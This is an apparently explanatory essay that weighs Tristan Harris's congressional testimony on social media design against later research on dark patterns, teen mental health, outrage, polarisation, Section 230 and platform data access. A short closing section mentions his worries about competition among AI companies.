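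Later research has weakened the basis for Hurwitz's doubts about harm. In an experiment published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans a dubious identity-theft protection plan. About 11% accepted it on a neutral screen, compared with 26% when the researchers used mild dark patterns and 42% when they used aggressive ones.

Hurwitz wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to test its existing powers before Congress gave it new ones. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the limits of the FTC's existing powers were "unknown, uncertain, untested". The FTC can already act against a company that deceives people about something that matters to their decision, whether online or in a shop.

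The agency went on to bring several large cases:

- **September 2020:** The company behind ABCmouse, a learning app for children, agreed to pay $10 million over claims that it had made subscriptions hard to cancel.
- **December 2022:** Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over claims that confusing buttons had led players to buy things by accident.
- **September 2025:** Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had signed people up for its Prime service without proper consent and made it difficult to leave.

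The FTC also ran into some of the limits Hurwitz had wondered about. In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use one of its main legal routes to get money back for consumers. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, because the agency had skipped a required step in writing it.

The cases show that Hurwitz was right to expect a lot from existing law. But they concern money people didn't mean to spend, and an endless feed doesn't trick anyone into buying a subscription. To challenge the feed as unfair, the FTC would have to show that it causes substantial injury.

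### Where the 170% came from

Harris's clearest example of harm was the mental health of teenage girls. He told the House that "high-depressive symptoms" among them had increased 170% after 2010, with the rise of Instagram. His prepared statement gives the ages as 13 to 18 and the period as 2010 to 2017. He had told the Senate in 2019 that the same percentage applied to girls aged 10 to 14.

A rise of 170% would mean the number had nearly tripled. The statement cites a 2018 paper by the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues, but the figure can't come from that paper. Its data end in 2015 and show a 58% rise in the share of girls with high depressive symptoms.

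Harris, or whoever made his chart, may have misread a percentage. In a large federal survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from 11.9% in 2010 to 20.0% in 2017. The later figure is about 170% of the earlier one, a rise of about 70%. The claim about younger girls may come from data on self-harm instead. Melissa Mercado and colleagues reported in 2017 that emergency visits for self-harm by girls aged 10 to 14 rose from 110 to 318 per 100,000 between 2009 and 2015.

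Harris was describing a real and serious change, but his figure for the rise in depression was probably more than twice the actual rise. Changes in how doctors screen for and record these problems may also explain part of the increase in hospital figures.

### Did social media cause it?

Harris wrote that researchers such as Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, linked the rise directly to social media. Other researchers disagreed. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that this approach hid the problem, partly because it combined social media with other uses of screens. Correlations can't settle the dispute, since unhappiness may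 lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

The best evidence for a causal effect on mental health comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one group at a time. A 2022 paper by Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student in the middle of the group down about 3 percentiles. The students were adults, though, and Facebook didn't yet have the feeds and recommendations that worried Harris.

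Experiments on more recent versions have also found small effects. In a 2025 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied more than 35,000 people who had agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram for pay before the 2020 election. Those who stayed away for six weeks felt better than those who left for only one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25. But someone who quits alone may miss out on what their friends are doing, so this kind of experiment could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving together.

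Studies that follow younger adolescents have reached conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten, and reported in 2025 that when a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher depressive symptoms were not followed by increased use, so the children didn't seem to be turning to social media because they were depressed. But around the start of 2026, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues reported that they had followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression in boys or girls.

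Neither team decided which children used social media, so something else in the children's lives could still explain the results. In January 2026, researchers including Orben announced a randomised trial with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, in northern England. It should provide much better evidence about the age group Harris discussed.

A small average harm can also hide serious harm to a few people. In a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a parent quoted internal documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company, including a warning that people suffering from depression and self-harm "go down IG rabbit holes" on Instagram. The parent chose the quotations to make a case, and they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that people inside the company recognised the danger. The research so far supports the view that the average harm is small, at least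 for young adults, and perhaps large for some vulnerable teenagers. It doesn't show that social media caused most of the rise since 2010.

### Bills and lawsuits

Members of Congress had been working on children's use of technology before Harris appeared, so his testimony does not account for everything that followed. Kathy Castor of Florida, for example, raised autoplay herself when she questioned him. Two months after the hearing, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the KIDS Act, which would have banned autoplay and push alerts for users under 16. Castor sponsored a version in the House, but neither chamber voted on the bill.

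Congress passed the CAMRA Act in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The act, first introduced in 2018, funds research by the National Institutes of Health on how technology and media affect children. It does not require platforms to change anything.

The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee introduced in 2022, is closer to what Harris wanted. It would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. This is much weaker than the fiduciary duty Harris proposed, because a platform could meet it and still sell ads. Civil liberties groups have opposed the bill, fearing that cautious companies would remove lawful posts about subjects such as sexuality and mental health.

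The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 as part of a package that later lapsed in the House. Supporters tried again, and the documents for a December 2025 House hearing include a letter of support from 408 organisations (US House of Representatives, 2025). In June 2026 the House passed its own package of children's safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Act and sent it to the full Senate. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the two chambers would still have to work out their differences.

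Families, school districts and state attorneys general have sued social media companies, mostly over design features such as endless feeds and notifications, to get around Section 230. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using their services as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the apps had harmed one woman, not whether they had caused a national rise in depression.

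## April 2021: the Senate hearing on algorithms and amplification

Harris was much better known by his third testimony. He was the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary released in September 2020, and he told senators that an estimated 100 million people had seen it. Witnesses testified online because of the pandemic, and Harris spoke from Hawaii, where it was four in the morning.

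The 6 January attack on the Capitol had made the subject more urgent. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said extremists had organised and spread disinformation on some of the platforms represented on the panel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook, Twitter, YouTube are pressed on ‘poisonous’ algorithms* (2021). He also described a militia page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, that Facebook had left up although users had reportedly flagged it at least 455 times.

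Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee, said he had no particular bill in mind, according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27*. He saw nothing inherently wrong with ranking algorithms, since people need help sorting through so many posts. He worried about amplification, in which a platform spreads a post further than its author's followers would. Ben Sasse of Nebraska, the subcommittee's senior Republican, warned against turning a complicated problem into a story of heroes and villains and then adopting the most readily available regulation.

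### Why better moderation wouldn't be enough

In his prepared statement, which Hendrix (2021) published in *Opening testimonies*, Harris predicted that the companies would claim to catch "XX% more hate speech" and to have removed "XX billions of fake accounts", leaving the numbers blank. He compared this to Exxon talking about how many trees it had planted.

Alexandra Veitch of YouTube testified that only 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules, a drop of more than 70% since 2017. Monika Bickert said that of the hate speech Facebook removed, it found more than 95% before anyone reported it. Harris welcomed such efforts but said they only skimmed "the major harm off the top".

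Because these companies sell attention, Harris said, people are worth more to them when they are "addicted, outraged, polarized, narcissistic, and disinformed". Deleting posts doesn't change that incentive. If YouTube eliminated the 18 in every 10,000 views that go to rule-breaking videos, its software would still be recommending videos to the people watching in the other 9,982 cases, and plenty of videos make people angry without breaking a rule. Harris gave the example of someone who clicks on a couple of articles saying that masks don't work and will then see endless evidence for that view, while a neighbour sees endless evidence against it.

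This is a good argument against relying on deletion, but platforms can also change what they recommend. Veitch said that changes in 2019 had led Americans to spend 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to, and that YouTube would accept lower engagement as a result. An advertising company can evidently act against its short-term interest, at least when the material is embarrassing to it.

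Harris also revised his diagnosis when Sasse asked about other business models, saying the design of social media mattered more than its funding. A newspaper might pay a journalist $100,000 a year, but a social network gets its users to write for nothing and replaces the editor with an algorithm. Harris called this process "values blind", because the software spreads posts without assessing what they do to people. If he was right, charging for subscriptions wouldn't be enough, since subscribers could still post outrage that goes viral. He repeated his 2019 idea of taxing away the profit from heavy use, but the tax wouldn't stop posts from going viral either.

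### The information bomb

Harris's newest argument was about national security. If Russia or China tried to fly a plane into the United States, he said, the Department of Defense would shoot it down. But if they sent an "information bomb", a "white gloved algorithm" would ask which zip code they wanted to target. He compared social media's effect on the nation state to the cannon's effect on the castle, because fighter jets and passport controls can't stop an attacker who reaches citizens through their phones.

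Foreign governments use social media this way, as Russia did in 2016, but Harris made it sound easier than it was. Since 2018, Facebook had required buyers of American political ads to prove their identity and location, although people can evade such checks. Reaching voters also doesn't necessarily persuade them. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to posts from Russian influence accounts in 2016. They found no measurable link between that exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only one platform and one campaign, so other operations may have had a larger effect.

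Harris also made a second version of the argument that didn't involve a foreign attacker. During the Cold War, the United States built underground bases so that its government could keep working after a nuclear strike. He said social media had already disrupted the government from within, because a country that can't agree on what is true can't deal with climate change or a pandemic. This argument depends on whether the platforms do divide people.

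He then described two futures. In the Chinese one, the state uses digital technology for surveillance and censorship, as in George Orwell's novels. In the Western one, which he likened to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people distract and enrage themselves until they can no longer govern. He wanted a "digital open society" that avoided both, but he didn't say what laws it would need. Unlike his January 2020 statement, which listed six policy directions, this one listed none. That is a serious gap, because a government with enough power to suppress disinformation would also have some of the power he feared.

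### What the companies said

Sasse thought the companies and Harris were talking past each other, so he asked each company what was wrong with Harris's argument that their business model was addiction.

Bickert said Facebook cared about whether people would still value it years later. She argued that keeping someone online for a few more minutes would be self-defeating if it left them angry and less likely to return, and that advertisers didn't want to appear beside extreme posts. She pointed to a 2018 change that favoured posts from friends and family over news. According to her prepared statement, the change cut time spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value.

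That figure may not measure the change she described. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave it in January 2018 for changes made the previous quarter, which included showing fewer viral videos. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, in which company researchers warned that the 2018 change was rewarding outrage. The new system gave extra weight to comments and shares, and people also comment on things that infuriate them.

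Lauren Culbertson of Twitter said that ranking could reduce screen time because it let her catch up on the day's news and log off. Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee* reports that Veitch mentioned YouTube's timers and more than a billion reminders to take a break. Neither addressed whether longer use brought in more money.

Coons asked whether the companies paid staff to increase engagement. Bickert said Facebook didn't pay engineers "simply to increase time on the site". Harris replied that Facebook still measured success by the number of sessions and how many people had used it in the past seven days. Both statements could be true, because a company can reward frequent visits without rewarding long ones.

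The companies also emphasised user controls. Facebook and Twitter let people switch to a chronological feed, and Facebook offered a feed of chosen favourites and a button explaining why a post had appeared. Twitter was funding Bluesky, a project to let people choose among ranking systems, much as Stephen Wolfram had proposed in 2019. Bluesky has since become a separate social network that offers this choice. But these controls do not change the default feed, which Harris was objecting to.

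That month, before the verdict in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, Facebook had briefly limited the spread of posts that its software flagged as likely to break the rules. Coons asked why it didn't always do so. Bickert said the software also flagged innocent posts, so the company used the measure only in emergencies. This was one of the hearing's more useful answers, because it gave a reason other than profit for leaving a safeguard off.

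### Europe and the rabbit hole

Durbin asked Harris why the European Union was acting more boldly than the United States. Harris said that Americans highly value free speech and that technology was changing faster than institutions could respond. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee press release, he contrasted hundreds of billions of daily messages on Facebook and WhatsApp with about 100 fact checks. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall in fact-checking because most of those messages are private conversations that nobody would want a fact-checker to read.

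Durbin suggested that the platforms' influence on behaviour violated the basic premise of the European rules. Harris said a ban on manipulation would disqualify all three companies on the panel, and TikTok too. The rules were probably those in the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed six days earlier. The final law bans some manipulative AI, but only where it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban took effect in February 2025 and hasn't put any of those platforms out of business in Europe.

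Joan Donovan agreed with Harris that the problem lay in the design of the platforms. He had said that personalisation steers each person into a "different rabbit hole of reality", but in her prepared statement she called it a misconception that echo chambers are hyper-personalised. She thought algorithms sort people with similar interests into groups and serve each group similar posts.

Donovan said four things draw people in. They see the same claim repeatedly on one platform, then see it again on others, which makes it seem more credible. Search engines always return some answer, even a false one. And once someone has searched for a conspiracy theory, the platform keeps recommending more. Donovan joked nervously that her computer thought she was a white supremacist, because YouTube kept recommending the material she studied. Her experience shows how a system can reinforce an interest, but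 it isn't typical, because she searches for this material as part of her research.

Donovan wanted platforms to have a legal duty to put "timely, local, relevant, and accurate information" in their feeds. She compared misinformation to second-hand smoke because it burdens others, such as health workers who have to keep explaining that vaccines contain no microchips. Her proposal was more specific than anything in Harris's statement, but it would require someone to decide what counts as accurate.

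### Does outrage spread faster?

Harris had told senators in 2019 that each word of moral outrage added to a tweet raised its retweet rate by 17%. The figure comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, in which Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, which appear in both a dictionary of moral language and a dictionary of emotional language. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 20% more retweets on average.

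The 17% figure applied only to same-sex marriage and did not measure outrage. On that topic, positive moral-emotional words went with 92% more retweets, while negative ones such as "hate" went with 13% fewer. Harris had taken his number from the only topic where negative moral language seemed to reduce retweets. On climate change, negative words went with 31% more retweets.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted the whole approach in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They applied the method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two. They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, and this absurd measure predicted more sharing in four of the six.

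The effect has held up better in later research. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 849,266 tweets and found 15% more sharing for each moral-emotional word. The average across 27 studies was 12%. Emotional moral language is therefore probably shared somewhat more, but much of it isn't outrage. Like the false-news study Harris cited in 2020, this research measures what people share, not how much a platform's ranking adds to that sharing.

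### Do feeds make people more polarised?

A ranking system could show people more hostile posts without changing what they believe, so the two effects need separate evidence. The evidence is stronger for Harris's claims about what people see. In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for several hundred users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

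The largest experiments on beliefs took place around the 2020 election, with Meta's cooperation, and were published in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, but those users didn't become less polarised either.

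The timing makes these results harder to interpret. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures during the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its normal feed. The researchers may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. The study also lasted only three months, a short time to undo years of influence.

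More recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) have found effects on beliefs. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of growing hostility in the United States, although they didn't show that the change would last.

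In a 2026 paper, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users of X spent seven weeks with either an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. For example, it made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. It didn't make them dislike the other party more. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, possibly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through the algorithm.

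The X experiments show that ranking can influence political attitudes, an important part of Harris's claim, but not that social media caused most of America's division. Levi Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who were the least likely to use social media. Harris's statement that the platforms' "entire model is predicated on dividing society" goes well beyond this evidence.

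### Liability for amplification

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, was tired of hearings that produced no results. He asked Harris whether he would vote for a bill removing Section 230 protection from platforms that optimise for engagement. When Harris called it "a very interesting directional proposal" and said he would need to know the details, Kennedy accused him of dodging.

About two weeks later, Harris and Aza Raskin discussed the hearing on their podcast. The takeaways in the Center for Humane Technology's *Mr. Harris Zooms to Washington* (2021) say changing Section 230 would be "necessary but not sufficient", which would have been a clearer answer at the hearing. They also say lawmakers were ready to act but needed more guidance on specific policies.

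Under the narrower proposals, a platform would keep its protection for hosting a post but could lose it for recommending one. Suppose someone posts a call to attack a mosque. The platform would stay protected if only the author's followers saw the post, but if its algorithm recommended the post to strangers and one of them carried out the attack, the victims could sue. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a House bill that came up at the hearing, took this approach for cases involving civil rights violations and international terrorism.

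Critics object that such a law would suppress legal speech. A platform can't tell in advance which posts will lead to a lawsuit, so it may stop recommending anything extreme, including speech that the First Amendment protects. In CJR's *Congress fails to grapple with social-networking algorithms* (2021), Will Duffield calls this "legislative censorship by fiat". He also notes that much radicalisation happens in private groups and messages, which the bill wouldn't cover. Losing Section 230 also wouldn't make a platform liable for everything it spreads, because most false or divisive statements are legal.

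In October 2021, House Democrats including Frank Pallone proposed removing Section 230 protection when a platform knowingly or recklessly makes a personalised recommendation that contributes to serious injury. Senators John Curtis of Utah and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent injuries caused by their recommendation algorithms. The following month, Durbin and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina proposed repealing Section 230 altogether after two years. None of these bills had become law by December 2026.

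The courts have moved further than Congress. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform engages in its own expression when it curates posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

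If a recommendation is a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not, because that law covers other people's speech. A federal appeals court followed this reasoning in August 2024 and let a mother sue TikTok over a choking video it had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died. In February 2025, another appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook and the 2015 Charleston church shooting. In October, the Supreme Court declined to hear that case.

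Other plaintiffs have avoided the question by suing over design features, as in the cases that led to the March 2026 verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230 (with Ben Sperry)*, Sperry, a researcher at the International Center for Law and Economics, discusses whether such cases could permanently dismantle Section 230's protection.

### Letting researchers see the data

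Coons made a more modest request, asking YouTube to disclose how often it had recommended videos that it later removed. YouTube shows how many times people have viewed a video but not how often it has recommended one. Veitch answered that of the 9.3 million videos YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2020, it took down more than 70% before they reached ten views. That leaves up to 2.8 million that did reach ten. She called his request "an interesting idea" but wouldn't commit to it. The Mozilla Foundation noted that YouTube had repeatedly refused similar requests from the British Parliament.

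In December 2021, Coons, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Rob Portman of Ohio announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the bill, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to supply data for approved studies, with privacy protections. Senators introduced versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither reached a vote in the full Senate. Meanwhile, researchers lost some access they already had when Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading, in 2024.

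The European Union has gone further. Since October 2025, its Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

A Senate Commerce subcommittee held another hearing on persuasive technology on 9 December 2021. Jackson (2021) wrote in *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson* that one could argue these companies already have a fiduciary responsibility to pursue engagement at all costs, because investors value them by engagement and advertising revenue. The fiduciary duty to users that Harris called for would therefore have to override the one that companies believe they owe their shareholders.

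### From social media to AI

Harris has since applied his argument about incentives to companies that build artificial intelligence. In a 2025 TED talk, he said the race to release ever more powerful systems pushes these companies to take shortcuts on safety. He again described two bad futures, one in which everyone has dangerous technology and one in which a few companies and governments control it. In a March 2026 podcast interview (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*), he discussed how his work on social media had led to these concerns.

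The comparison fits competition better than advertising. AI companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers, so they don't necessarily profit when someone spends longer with a chatbot. That may be changing, since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.
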